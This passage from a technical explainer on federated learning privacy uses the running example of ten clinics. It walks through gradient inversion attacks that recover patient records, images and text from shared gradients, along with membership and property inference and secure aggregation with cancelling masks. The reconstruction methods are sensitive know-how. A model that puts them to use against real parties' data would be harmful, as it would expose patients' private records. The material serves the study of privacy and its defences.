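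The ten clinics also have to decide how to average their results, which again means choosing weights. *Federated Transfer Learning for Medical Image Classification under Mixed Skew* (2026), which studies skin lesions at six parties of unequal size, reports each party's accuracy, the weighted and unweighted averages, and the variance between parties. If the ten clinics looked only at the weighted average, they could easily overlook a model that fails at the smallest clinic.

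## What one party's gradient reveals about its records

A party's records are most at risk when the server sees its gradient from a single training step before it is mixed with anyone else's. Under plain FedSGD, this happens in every round. The server also knows the parameters at which the party computed the gradient, because it sent them out. An honest-but-curious server can then try to reconstruct the records from the gradient, an attack called gradient inversion. For some models, if the gradient comes from a single record, the server can recover that record by division alone.

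### Recovering a record by division

Neural networks for tables of numbers usually begin with a fully connected layer. Each neuron in the layer multiplies every number in the record $x$ by a weight, then sums the products and a bias parameter $b$ to give $z=w\cdot x+b$. Many networks then apply a ReLU, a function that outputs $z$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A record activates a neuron if it makes $z$ positive.

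Let $\ell$ be the loss on the record, and let $c=\partial\ell/\partial z$ be the rate at which the loss changes with $z$. Raising the $i$-th weight by a small amount raises $z$ by $x_i$ times that amount, and raising the bias raises $z$ by the same amount. The chain rule therefore gives

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial w}=c\,x,\qquad \frac{\partial\ell}{\partial b}=c.$$

The weight gradient is the record times a single number, and the bias gradient is that number. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient therefore gives the record, whatever the later layers look like. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traces this observation to 2017.

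For example, a record might hold a patient's age (64), temperature (38.2 °C) and length of stay (5 days). If $c=-0.25$, the weight gradient is (−16, −9.55, −1.25) and the bias gradient is −0.25. Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the record, (64, 38.2, 5). If the clinics rescale their columns before training, the division gives the rescaled values, which the server can convert back if it knows the scaling constants.

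The division fails at any neuron that the record does not activate, because $c$ and both gradients are then zero. But one active neuron is enough, and a layer usually has hundreds. Leaving out the biases would help only a little, because the weight gradient would still be proportional to the record. Anyone who knew one of the record's nonzero values could then calculate the rest.

### How a batch mixes records

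A party normally averages its gradient over a batch of records. If $c_i$ is the contribution of record $i$ to a neuron's bias gradient, the ratio becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i x_i}{\sum_i c_i}=\sum_i \alpha_i x_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{c_i}{\sum_k c_k}.$$

This is a weighted mixture of the records that activate the neuron. Bouros and Liavas (2026) point out in *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* that the weights always add up to 1. Some can be negative, so the mixture may lie outside the range of the records.

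A second patient now joins the batch, aged 40, with a temperature of 36.6 °C and a stay of 1 day. Both patients activate neuron A, and they contribute −0.25 and 0.05 to its bias gradient, which is therefore −0.2. The weight gradient is (−14, −7.72, −1.2). Dividing it by the bias gradient gives (70, 38.6, 6), which is a plausible patient record but matches neither patient in the batch.

Now suppose that only the first patient activates neuron B. The ratio at B is exactly the first patient's record. With that record, the server can calculate what the first patient contributed at A and subtract it. The remainder at A is (2, 1.83, 0.05) for the weights and 0.05 for the bias. Dividing the weights' remainder by the bias's gives (40, 36.6, 1), the second patient's record.

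Whether a neuron responds to only one record depends on how evenly the neurons respond. If each record activated each neuron with probability one half, independently, a neuron would respond to exactly one record in a batch of ten with probability 10/1,024, or about 1%. A layer of 1,000 neurons would have about ten such neurons. With a batch of 100, the probability would fall to about $10^{-28}$, and the method would have no such neurons to work with. In real networks, some neurons respond to nearly every record, but others respond to very few, which makes larger batches recoverable.

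### Labels

The label is often the most sensitive part of a medical record, since it may be the diagnosis. A classification model computes one score per class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_k$. With the usual loss, cross-entropy, the gradient for the last layer's bias at class $k$ is $p_k$ for every wrong class and $p_k-1$ for the right one, so only the right class has a negative entry. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct, the bias gradient is (0.5, −0.7, 0.2), and the server can identify the label from the negative entry.

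For a batch, each entry is the average predicted probability of a class minus the share of records with that label. If the average predictions were again 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a gradient of (0.1, −0.1, 0) would mean that 40% of the batch had the first diagnosis, 40% the second and 20% the third. The server has to estimate the average predictions to calculate these shares. The shares don't identify which record has which label.

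### Recovering whole batches

*SPEAR* (Dimitrov, Baader and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first method for recovering batches of more than one record exactly without tampering with the model. Each neuron's weight gradient is a combination of the same few records. From these gradients, an attacker can work out which combinations are possible and usually how many records there are, but not which combinations are the records themselves. Because of the ReLU, a single record in an untrained network activates only about half the neurons and contributes exactly zero to the gradients of the others, while a mixture of several records has far fewer zeros. The method therefore identifies the records by looking for the combinations with the most zeros.

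On a network with 200 neurons per layer, SPEAR recovered 99% of batches of 20 small photographs, in about two minutes each. The rate fell to 63% for batches of 24, because the search takes exponentially longer as the batch grows. *SPEAR++* (Bakarsky, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) replaced the random search with a more efficient one. With 1,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 65, but only 41% of batches of 100 and none of 150. With 4,000 neurons per layer, it recovered every batch of 150, so a wider network can expose larger batches.

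Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, repeat the subtraction from the example with two patients. They recover every record that some neuron singles out and subtract its contributions. This leaves other neurons with only one unknown record, and they continue until there are no more neurons of this kind. A similar procedure decodes certain error-correcting codes, in which each received bit combines several bits of the message.

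A wrong subtraction would corrupt every later step, so the server needs to know which ratios are real records. It can run a candidate through its own copy of the model with each possible label and compare the result with the observed bias gradient. A real record matches exactly when paired with its true label, but a mixture such as (70, 38.6, 6) should not match with any label, so a match confirms the record and gives its label. In tests on eight datasets, the labels were correct for every recovered record.

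The table gives the average share of records that the method recovered from one gradient, without any tampering.

| Data | Batch of 64 | Batch of 128 | Batch of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 99.7% | 94.7% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 99.4% | 66.6% | 21.5% |
| HARUS (tables of phone motion data) | 100% | 47.5% | 11.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 48.4% | 1.7% | 0.2% |

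The study's headline result comes from the top row, where the attack recovered 94–100% of the images in ImageNet batches of up to 128. This holds only if the party sends the gradient of one FedSGD step and the network begins with a fully connected layer followed by a ReLU. The tests used a two-layer network with random starting parameters, as in the first round of training, although the abstract refers to an "honestly trained network". Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi also calculated in 64-bit arithmetic, which is more precise than that used in most training. At lower precision, rounding errors could build up over many subtractions.

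It is hard to say whether the cascade or SPEAR++ is stronger. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 neurons, both recover almost everything at batches of about 64. The results for larger batches are not directly comparable, because Bakarsky and colleagues count whole batches with near-perfect reconstructions, while Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi count records. At a batch size of 128, the cascade still recovers two thirds of the images on average, which would be a serious leak even if it never recovered a whole batch.

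The cascade recovers unusual records first, because they activate neurons that few others do. In one batch of 256, it recovered 17, 18, 13, 10 and 3 records in successive passes, 61 in total, and then stalled. The first records recovered were mostly atypical, such as unusually dark photographs. If the same holds for medical data, patients with rare conditions or extreme measurements are the most exposed, and they may also be the easiest to identify.

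### Tables of numbers

The ten clinics would probably train on tables, and the closed-form methods apply directly to those. When Dimitrov and colleagues tested SPEAR on batches of 16 census records, it recovered every categorical entry. Its average error on the numerical entries was 20, compared with 4,923 for an earlier attack designed for tables.

SPEAR and SPEAR++ need a batch no larger than the number of columns, which Diana and colleagues say is rarely the case for tables. They would not work, for example, on a clinic's table with 20 columns and batches of 50. The cascade has no such strict limit, but it also works less well with few columns. A neuron can single out a record only if the record lies on the outside of the batch's cloud of points, and with few columns most points lie inside. Subtracting the outer records exposes some of the inner ones, but the process can stop before it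 recovers them all.

The HARUS results roughly indicate the risk to the clinics if they trained a similar network on tables with as many columns (several hundred). If each clinic sent one gradient averaged over all its records, the smallest clinic's 100 records would fall between the batch of 64, where the server recovered every record, and the batch of 128, where it recovered 47.5%. The middle clinics have 550 records each, and the recovery rates of 6.0% at a batch of 400 and 2.4% at 800 suggest that each would expose between 13 and 33 patients. The largest clinic's 5,500 records are far beyond the largest batch tested, 1,024, at which the server still recovered 2%. If the clinics instead computed each gradient on a batch of 50, the largest clinic's size would no longer protect it, and the server might recover every record in the batch.

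A simpler model would reveal much less. Two-class logistic regression effectively has a single neuron, so the server gets only one ratio from each gradient. For a batch, that ratio is a mixture of the patients' records. The mixture still reveals something about the patients, and a batch of one would reveal the whole record.

Some researchers have thought tables safer than images because a wrong reconstruction is hard to spot. Diana and colleagues show failed reconstructions from an earlier attack in which the photographs look wrong at a glance but the income records do not. This difficulty gives some protection against attacks that produce approximate guesses, but much less against methods that check each record against the gradient, as the cascade does.

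### Searching for records that fit the gradient

Most image networks begin with convolutional layers, to which the simple ratio does not apply. The server can search instead. It starts with random noise, computes the gradient that the noise would produce, and adjusts the noise step by step until its gradient resembles the observed one. In symbols, it looks for a record $x'$ and label $y'$ that minimise

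$$d\big(\nabla\ell(x',y'),\,g\big),$$

where $g$ is the party's gradient and $d$ is a measure of distance. Zhu, Liu and Han introduced this method, gradient matching, in 2019. A year later, Geiping and colleagues improved it by comparing only the directions of the gradients and favouring smooth images. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, the core of the method has hardly changed since.

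Unlike division, the search gives approximate results and can return a wrong answer. Larger batches make the search harder because more combinations of images fit the gradient about equally well.

*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), a survey with its own experiments, found that higher resolution, more complex networks and further training also weaken the method, and that doubling the resolution weakens it more than doubling the batch size does.

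A server can also combine the two routes. Bouros and Liavas restricted the search to images consistent with the mixtures that fully connected layers reveal. They tested this on a fully connected network after 20 passes of training on CIFAR-10, and scored the results by visual difference from the originals, where 0 means identical. With a batch of 64 images, one version of their method scored 0.21, compared with 0.48 for plain gradient matching. With 256, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.59 and 0.60. The server did not need to know the exact batch size, since guessing too high often improved the results.

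Architecture can matter more than batch size. Valadi and colleagues attacked five modern image networks under conditions that favoured the server, with one image per batch and a known label. They recovered recognisable structure only from Swin-T, faint traces of colour from two others, and almost nothing but noise from the remaining two. Small design choices also made a large difference. One version of the ResNet-18 network leaked recognisable images, while another of the same size, with its normalisation steps in a different place, did not.

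These failures do not prove that the gradient lacks the information. Valadi and colleagues tested whether a step from noise towards the true image improved the match more than random steps of the same length. For three object-detection networks in normal training, a random step did better at 88–97% of the points they tested, so the search had little to guide it. For two of the resistant image classifiers, in versions adapted to small images, the step towards the true image nearly always did better, yet the attack still failed, so a better search might succeed there. The study also leaves out attackers who have learned from other data what typical images look like, and it cites one such attack that reconstructed full-size photographs.

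*CENSOR* (2025) tested five gradient-matching attacks with one image per batch and found that most succeeded only early in training. By contrast, the ratio does not depend on how well the model fits a record. A better fit makes $c$ smaller, but $c$ cancels in the division unless it is zero or too small to compute accurately. Dimitrov and colleagues found that SPEAR worked well on trained networks and often needed fewer steps than on untrained ones. Letting a clinic join only once the model is partly trained would therefore be a poor defence if the model begins with a fully connected layer.

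Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The Swedish data protection authority concluded that the shared parameters might expose patient data through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. The model used tabular data, so the image results do not show that the authority was too cautious. Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their findings apply to other kinds of data.

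### Text

A language model first looks up each word, or piece of a word, in a table with one row of numbers per vocabulary entry. Rows it does not look up have no effect on the loss through this step, so their gradients are zero. The rows with non-zero gradients therefore reveal which words are in the batch, but not their order. If a clinic trained on its discharge letters, these words could include names and diagnoses. Some models use the same table again to predict the next word, which gives every row a non-zero gradient and makes the words in the batch harder to identify.

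The parties can block this route by keeping the table fixed and not sharing a gradient for it. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) notes that many text attacks assume the parties train the table and switch off dropout, a common technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training.

But the other layers leak text too. In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) used the gradients of the attention layers, which combine information from different words, instead of the table's gradient. Like the weight gradients in SPEAR, these show which combinations of the layer's inputs are possible. The researchers searched for words whose internal representations were consistent with the gradients of several layers at once. They assumed that the server had access to the number of texts and their lengths.

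The attack reconstructed passages of 16 word pieces from the gradients of Gemma-3-4B, a text-generating model. The reconstructions scored 98.8 out of 100 for overlap with the original for a batch of one passage and 92.2 for a batch of eight. Storing the gradients at lower precision reduced the score for a batch of four only from 99.1 to 94.5, but reduced an earlier attack's score to zero. EmbeddingGemma, which reads a whole passage at once, was harder to attack. For a single passage of 256 word pieces, the score was 64.5 for the words but only 26.5 when their order also counted.

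The method weakens as the total number of word pieces in the batch approaches the width of the model's internal representations, and it stops working once the two are equal. Kalikman and colleagues tested batches of up to 256 word pieces in total. Fifty discharge letters of 300 word pieces each would total 15,000, well above the width of most language models, so this attack should fail on them. A batch of one short letter would be much more exposed.

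### A server that alters the model

A dishonest server can recover more because it can choose parameters that make records easier to separate. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi altered the parameters and recovered more than 90% of the records in batches of several hundred on many of their datasets. Diana and colleagues recovered exact records from large batches of tabular data, including numerical outcomes as well as class labels. Parties can detect some of these changes, but only if they inspect the model they receive before they train it.

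## What still leaks after local training, averaging and many rounds

Most of the attacks in the previous section need one party's gradient from a single training step. In a FedAvg run, each party uploads the result of many steps, and the other parties see only the average of all the uploads. Even an observer who sees more than this average may fail to rebuild any record. These obstacles give some protection, but less than one might expect.

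### Approximating a hidden training path

In a round of FedAvg, the server knows the parameters it sent to a party, $w_0$, and the parameters the party returned after $T$ local steps, $w_T$. It does not see the ones in between. If it also knows the learning rate $\eta$, it can calculate

$$\frac{w_0-w_T}{\eta T}=\frac1T\sum_{\tau=0}^{T-1}g_\tau(w_\tau),$$

where $g_\tau(w_\tau)$ is the gradient the party used at step $\tau$. The result is the average gradient along the party's path, which usually differs from the gradient at $w_0$.

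Suppose the smallest clinic trains the one-parameter model from $w=2$ with a learning rate of 0.1. Its loss, $\tfrac12(w+8)^2$, has its minimum at −8. The first two gradients are 10 and 9, so their average is 9.5. A server that mistook this average for the gradient at 2 would place the minimum at 2 − 9.5 = −7.5. After 20 steps the average gradient is 4.4, and the same mistake would give −2.4. The gradient equals 4.4 at about −3.6 on the training path, and a server that used that point instead would correctly get −8. The server is not given this point, but a network's update contains many thousands of numbers, so the server can search for the point and the records together.

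An older approach, used in *Data Leakage in Federated Averaging* (2022), replays the local training on candidate images and adjusts the images until they produce the observed update. The computation grows with the number of steps. Surrogate methods avoid the replay. SME (surrogate model extension, 2023) looks for one point on the straight line between $w_0$ and $w_T$ where the candidate images' gradient has the same direction as the update. *NL-SME* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2025) lets the point leave the line, with a penalty for moving far from the line, and averages the gradients at two points on either side.

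Ghosh and Bhattacharya (2026), in *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning*, average the gradient along a whole curve. Their method, PI-SME, models the hidden path as

$$w(t)=(1-t)^2w_0+2(1-t)t\,P+t^2w_T,$$

where the attacker adjusts $P$ to bend the curve. It then approximates the average gradient by a weighted sum over a few fixed points,

$$G=\sum_{i=1}^m c_i\,\nabla\ell\big(w(t_i);\hat X\big),$$

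and changes the candidate images $\hat X$ and the curve until $G$ points the same way as the update. The points and weights come from Gauss–Legendre quadrature, a standard rule for approximating integrals. With three points, for instance, the rule takes $t$ = 0.11, 0.5 and 0.89, with weights of 5/18, 8/18 and 5/18. Ghosh and Bhattacharya used seven points, though three did almost as well.

Using more than one point helps because a network's path bends in many dimensions, and there may be no single point whose gradient matches the average. Ghosh and Bhattacharya checked this on a real training path, using the true images. They measured misalignment as 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two directions, so 0 is a perfect match. After 100 steps, misalignment was 0.024 for the best single point on the path and 0.008 for two points on a fitted curve. After 250 steps, it was 0.045 and 0.014,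 respectively.

The table shows how well four methods reconstructed images from CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 categories. The NL-SME results are for an earlier version of that method.

| Method | Where it evaluates the gradient | 100 local steps | 250 local steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step matching | The starting parameters | 15.0 dB | 12.3 dB |
| SME | One point on the line | 21.9 dB | 18.3 dB |
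| NL-SME | One point on a curve | 25.8 dB | 20.3 dB |
| PI-SME | Seven points on a curve | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

The decibel figures are peak signal-to-noise ratios. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the ratio is $10\log_{10}(1/\text{MSE})$, where MSE is the mean squared error per pixel. At 20 dB, the typical error is 10% of the full range, and every further 6 dB halves it. PI-SME's typical error was therefore about 4.7% after 100 steps and 6.9% after 250, compared with 18% and 24% for the single-step method. A plain grey square would score roughly 12 dB on such photographs, an error of about 25%, so the single-step method had recovered almost nothing after 250 steps.

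A hundred local steps did not hide the training images. In Xia and colleagues' own tests, a revised version of NL-SME reached 26.1 dB after 100 steps and 23.9 dB after 250. The two teams did not run their newest methods on the same images, so it is unclear which method is better.

The tests were small, however. The networks had two convolutional and two fully connected layers, and the photographs were 32 pixels wide. Xia and colleagues gave each party only 50 images, in batches of 10, so 100 steps went through the same images 20 times. Ghosh and Bhattacharya do not state the number of images, but their numbers of steps and passes are consistent with the same setup. The largest clinic would take 110 steps in one pass over its 5,500 records, so an attacker would have to separate more than 100 times as many records from an update of the same size.

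Xia and colleagues also assumed that the server knew every label, and they mainly attacked untrained networks. On medical images 64 pixels wide, with 20 images per party, their score fell to 18.5 dB, an error of about 12%. When Ghosh and Bhattacharya reduced the number of categories from 100 to 10, PI-SME and both rival surrogate methods did worse, which suggests that a model with only two diagnoses might leak less through this route.

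### Which objections still hold

Du, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, made the most detailed case that gradient inversion poses little threat in practice. They surveyed the field, tested the leading image attacks under a range of conditions, and concluded that the attacks are "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". The newer results contradict part of that conclusion.

Their evidence on local steps came from parties with few images, four or eight in the full-batch tests and at most 80 in the tests with several batches. They scored reconstructions by LPIPS, which uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. By four local steps, every reconstruction from full-batch training scored above 0.1. They also proved, for a simple type of network, that the reconstruction error accumulates with each step. But the proof assumes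 an attacker who treats the whole update as one gradient, a mistake that surrogate methods were designed to avoid.

By the same threshold, PI-SME succeeds on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, scoring 0.048 after 100 steps and 0.061 after 250. On CIFAR-100 it scores 0.149 and 0.248, which fails the threshold if both teams used the same version of LPIPS. The threshold may be too strict, since an image with typical pixel errors of 5% is usually easy to recognise. Either way, the claim that a few local steps prevent reconstruction no longer holds in general.

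Du and colleagues also wrote that solving equations would let an honest-but-curious server reconstruct only a single image, and only from a shallow network. SPEAR and the cascade have since recovered much larger batches, but neither gives a way to recover records exactly from an update that covers several local steps.

Other objections have stronger support. Du and colleagues attacked nine common image networks over 100 rounds of training and found high risk only in the early rounds. For VGG-11, one of the nine, the reconstructions stayed below 10 dB after about the fifteenth round. Xia and colleagues found a similar decline on handwritten characters, where all six attack methods they tested did worse after 20 rounds than on the untrained network. The clinics may still be at risk, because they would also send updates in the early rounds, and the server could keep them.

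Large images and large batches also remain difficult to reconstruct. Du and colleagues found that the attacks worked well only below 64 × 64 pixels and with fewer than 30 images per batch. Even good-looking reconstructions could lack the private part. Reconstructed pictures of clocks, for example, showed the outline but not the time.

They add a counting argument for why large datasets are hard to recover. If the records contain more numbers than the model has parameters, different sets of records can produce the same gradient. Suppose the clinics have tables with 20 columns and train a 5,569-parameter network with two layers of 64 neurons and one output. The smallest clinic's records contain 2,000 numbers, each middle clinic's 11,000, and the largest clinic's 110,000. One full-batch gradient could therefore determine only the smallest clinic's records. But the argument applies only to a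 single gradient, and over 100 rounds the server would receive about 557,000 numbers from each clinic, so counting alone would no longer rule out reconstruction at any of them. Later updates repeat much of what earlier ones contain, and Xia and colleagues used only one round, so their results don't show how much an attacker would gain from more rounds in practice.

Du and colleagues' tests also show that an attack's success depends heavily on how hard the search is. When they attacked GoogleNet, matching the entire gradient gave an LPIPS score of 0.205. Matching the gradient of one block, with only 2.3% of the parameters, gave a better (lower) score of 0.088 because the smaller search was easier.

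The evidence on simple defences is mixed. Du and colleagues found that most ways of coarsening the gradient stopped the attacks with an acceptable loss of accuracy. Rounding each value to two bits worked best, and in one test it lowered accuracy by at most 5%. Xia and colleagues did not test rounding, but when they discarded 90% of the gradient's entries at every local step, their attack's score on handwritten characters fell only from 24.2 to 23.0 dB. Both teams found that clipping alone hardly affected the attacks.

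Local steps alone give weak protection, while many records per update, a well-trained model and a resistant architecture give more. These findings come almost entirely from images. Du and colleagues deliberately tested only images, so their results provide little evidence about the tables the ten clinics would probably use.

### What a party can subtract from the average

The other parties never see an individual update, but each one knows its own. Suppose all parties take one full-batch step per round. From two successive sets of shared parameters and the learning rate, party $j$ can calculate the average gradient, $\bar g=\sum_k p_kg_k$. It then subtracts its own share and rescales:

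$$\frac{\bar g-p_jg_j}{1-p_j}=\sum_{k\ne j}\frac{p_k}{1-p_j}\,g_k.$$

With two parties, this is the other party's gradient. With more, it is an average of the others'.

In the one-parameter model with proportional weights, the ten clinics' average gradient is 1.53. The largest clinic subtracts its own contribution, 0.55 × 1, and divides the remaining 0.98 by the other nine clinics' total weight, 0.45, to get their weighted average gradient, 2.18. Each middle clinic has 12.2% of the weight in that average and the smallest has 2.2%, so the largest clinic cannot tell that the smallest has a gradient of 10.

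A small clinic that subtracts its own share is left with a less even mixture. For the smallest clinic, the largest clinic's update makes up 55.6% of what remains. If all the clinics make a full local pass in batches of 50 instead, the largest accounts for about 93% of the movement at low learning rates, so averaging barely disguises its update. Xia and colleagues tested a mixture in which the target's update made up 75% and the updates of four other parties made up 25%. Reconstructions from the mixture scored 25.1 dB, compared with 26.1 dB from the target's update alone. The largest clinic is therefore protected mainly by its 5,500 records, and less by the presence of the other clinics.

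In *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning*, Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026) used this subtraction to recover text. The attacker is an ordinary party that follows the protocol while training a language model with the other parties. After removing its own gradient, the attacker takes four steps.

1. It reads off which words the others used from the gradient of the model's word table.
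2. It builds candidate sentences from those words, one word at a time, guided by the gradient of the output layer and by what the language model considers likely.
3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would produce, and accepts the candidate if that gradient appears in the average at a consistent scale across several words.
4. It subtracts the accepted sentences' gradients and starts again on the remainder.

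The repeated subtraction, which resembles the cascade in the previous section, matters as much here. In one test, four other parties each contributed 32 short movie-review sentences of 16 word pieces. The attack exactly recovered 51 of the 128 sentences on the first pass and another 49 on later passes. The average mixed 2,048 word pieces, in a model whose internal representations have a width of 768. DAGER, an earlier text attack, stops working once the number of word pieces approaches that width. Shrikanth and colleagues report exact recovery of up to 80.2% of the other parties' sentences from averages with up to four times as many word pieces as the width. In one of their tests on company emails, with a mixture of the same size, the attack recovered 123 of 128 sentences, including a street address and telephone numbers.

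Larger mixtures protected the text much better. With 512 sentences of 16 word pieces, the attack recovered only 42 to 76, depending on the dataset, and it recovered almost none from still larger mixtures. Longer passages were also harder to recover, with a sharp drop at 96 word pieces. Shrikanth and colleagues designed the full method for one family of language models, which includes Pythia and GPT-J. A reduced version for GPT-2 was less reliable, and 38 of the 57 sentences it accepted were exact.

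The main result concerns parties that each send one raw gradient computed at the shared parameters, so it does not establish a risk after several local steps. Shrikanth and colleagues report that recovery stayed the same in 20 settings with different numbers of local steps and learning rates, but they do not explain how the attacker could subtract a sentence's contribution after local training has changed the parameters. The subtraction might work if the learning rates were so low that the parameters barely moved.

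The subtraction also works only if the server applies the plain average. When the server used FedAdam, which rescales each parameter's change separately, the attack recovered nothing. Shrikanth and colleagues caution that an attack designed for that rescaling might still succeed. Adding random noise to the gradients also reduced recovery to zero at every noise level they tested, while clipping made no difference.

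For the ten clinics, short free-text notes would be the most exposed. If each of the other nine sent a gradient from one batch of 50 notes, the average would cover 450 notes, and an attacker might recover some of them. Full discharge letters have hundreds of word pieces each, which makes them much longer than the texts on which the attack has worked.

### Membership and hidden properties

An observer can learn something private without reconstructing a record. If the clinics train a model on patients with one disease, membership inference can reveal a neighbour's diagnosis by showing that their record was in the training data. Property inference tests for a feature of part of a party's data, such as whether it includes patients from a particular care home, even if that feature is unrelated to the model's task.

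Melis, Song and colleagues demonstrated both from the position of an ordinary party in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2019). Their membership test used the word table. If every word of a text appeared in one of the other party's batches, they guessed that the text was in that party's data. This test never misses a member, but larger batches contain more words and so cause more false positives. In a two-party run on healthcare reviews, 92% of the positive guesses were right with batches of 32, and 62% with batches of 512.

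To infer a property of another party's data, the attacker needs its own examples with and without that property. In each round, it computes updates from both kinds of example at the current shared parameters and trains a classifier to tell them apart. It then applies the classifier to the other parties' updates. Melis and colleagues identified the medical specialty of the doctors under review almost perfectly, although the model was learning only to predict review scores. By following the updates over time, they could also tell when a particular person first appeared in another party's photographs.

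The attack worked less well in larger groups. With one batch per party per round, its AUC on face images was about 0.8 with 12 parties and declined beyond that, though some review authors remained identifiable among 30. Melis and colleagues also tested FedAvg with three and five parties, each making a full pass over its own data. They tried to detect a particular person who appeared in 80% of one party's photographs, which worked for two people and failed for two others. Local training and averaging therefore did not prevent the inference, but the test covered only small groups and a very common property.

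Melis and colleagues point out that record-level DP does not reliably prevent property inference, because a property shared by many records does not depend on any one of them. Party-level DP would limit it. They tried to train a gender classifier with party-level DP, but the model did not converge with any number of parties they tested, up to 30. They attribute this to the amount of noise, which disrupts training much less when there are thousands of parties.

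Also in 2019, Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr showed how to infer membership from a model's gradients and outputs over several rounds. They also described an active version, in which the attacker changes the shared parameters to raise the loss on a chosen record. If a party holds that record, its next local training tends to reduce that loss sharply.

*United We Defend* (2026) describes two newer attacks that also follow a record through the rounds. FedMIA measures the record's loss, or how closely its gradient matches a party's update, and uses the other parties' models to estimate the values to expect if the record was not in the data. FTA measures how quickly the loss falls, or the model's confidence rises, from round to round.

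An attacker can identify more members of the training data by combining measurements from many rounds. Suppose membership shifts a measurement by 0.2 standard deviations in each round, and the attacker accepts false alarms on 1% of non-members. With one round, the attacker would detect 1.7% of members. Averaging the measurement over 100 independent rounds would increase the shift to 2 standard deviations and the detection rate to 37%. The gain would be smaller in practice because each party's records stay the same, so real rounds are not independent.

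There are few measurements from 2026. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) tests attacks on a model with some DP noise, in a genomics challenge associated with NIST, the US standards agency. At $\varepsilon=200$, which offers practically no formal guarantee, an attack combining several kinds of classifier found 30.8% of members with at most 1% false alarms. A standard attack found none at the same false-alarm limit, so the choice of attack can decide whether a model appears safe. At $\varepsilon=10$, neither attack found any. The percentages are all multiples of one thirteenth, so the test may have included very few members, and the exact figures deserve little weight.

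### Whether small parties are more exposed

A small party's records stand out more in its own update, but averaging can hide them well. If individual records' gradients for one parameter have standard deviation $\sigma$ and come from the same population at every clinic, then in one full-batch step a typical record shifts the average gradient of a clinic with $n_k$ records by about $\sigma/n_k$. Chance differences among the other records shift it by about $\sigma/\sqrt{n_k}$. The record's effect is therefore about $1/\sqrt{n_k}$ of that chance variation, which is 10% at the smallest clinic and 1.3% at the largest.

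The same calculation for the averages gives the following shares.

| What the observer sees | Record at the smallest clinic | Record at a middle clinic | Record at the largest clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| That clinic's own gradient | 10% | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| The average with proportional weights | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| The average with equal weights | 6.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |

A model with many parameters gives the observer many such measurements, which makes every record easier to detect but doesn't change how the clinics compare. The smallest clinic is the most exposed if the server sees its individual upload, so it gains the most protection when the server sees only a proportional average. Equal weights would remove most of that protection, though they might give the smallest clinic a better model.

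Few experiments have tested how the amount of data a party holds affects reconstruction. Xia and colleagues increased a party's data from 10 to 200 images and found that reconstructions became steadily less accurate, which suggests that parties with less data are more exposed. But they kept the batch size and the number of passes over the data fixed, so parties with more images also took more training steps. With the data held at 50 images, their reconstructions were best after 25 steps and then declined, so the extra steps could explain part of the difference. According to *Mitigating Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), the effects of a party's record count and number of passes depend on the attack and the set-up.

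The smallest clinic's training schedule would expose it further. With 100 records, one pass in batches of 50 takes only two steps, so the clinic's upload stays close to a plain gradient. In Du and colleagues' tests, even the older attacks could reconstruct images after two steps. More local passes would not reliably protect the clinic, because surrogate methods have worked on image sets in that size range after many steps.

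## Hiding each party's upload from the server

To compute an average, the server needs the sum of the parties' updates but not the individual updates. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum to the server. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the first practical version, designed for phones that may lose their connection at any moment.

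### Masks that cancel

Suppose parties A, B and C have the updates 4, 7 and 2. They calculate modulo 100, adding or subtracting hundreds to keep every result between 0 and 99, so −24 becomes 76. Each pair agrees on a random number, called a mask, that nobody else knows. One party in the pair adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. A and B agree on 61, A and C on 85, and B and C on 30.

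| Party | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +61 + 85 | 50 |
| B | 7 | −61 + 30 | 76 |
| C | 2 | −85 − 30 | 87 |

The uploads add up to 213, which is 13 modulo 100, the sum of the updates 4, 7 and 2. Any other three updates with this sum would have been equally likely to produce these uploads, so the server learns only the sum.

Each pair uses Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on masks, even though all their messages pass through the server. A picks a secret number, say 6, and publishes the remainder of $5^6$ after division by 23, which is 8. B picks 7 and publishes the remainder of $5^7$, which is 17. A then computes $17^6$ and B computes $8^7$, and both get a remainder of 12. With much larger numbers, nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find the shared number from the two published ones. The pair uses the shared number to seed a pseudorandom generator,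 which produces a mask for every parameter.

The masks must be new in every round. If A reused its masks and its update rose from 4 to 9, its upload would rise from 50 to 55, and the server would see the change.

### When a party drops out

If C's connection fails before it uploads, the server's total is 50 + 76 = 126, or 26 modulo 100, but the two remaining updates sum to 11. The difference, 15, comes from the masks that A and B share with C (85 + 30 = 115, or 15 modulo 100). The server needs C's secret key to remove these masks, so C must leave the key with the others in advance, in a form that none of them can read alone.

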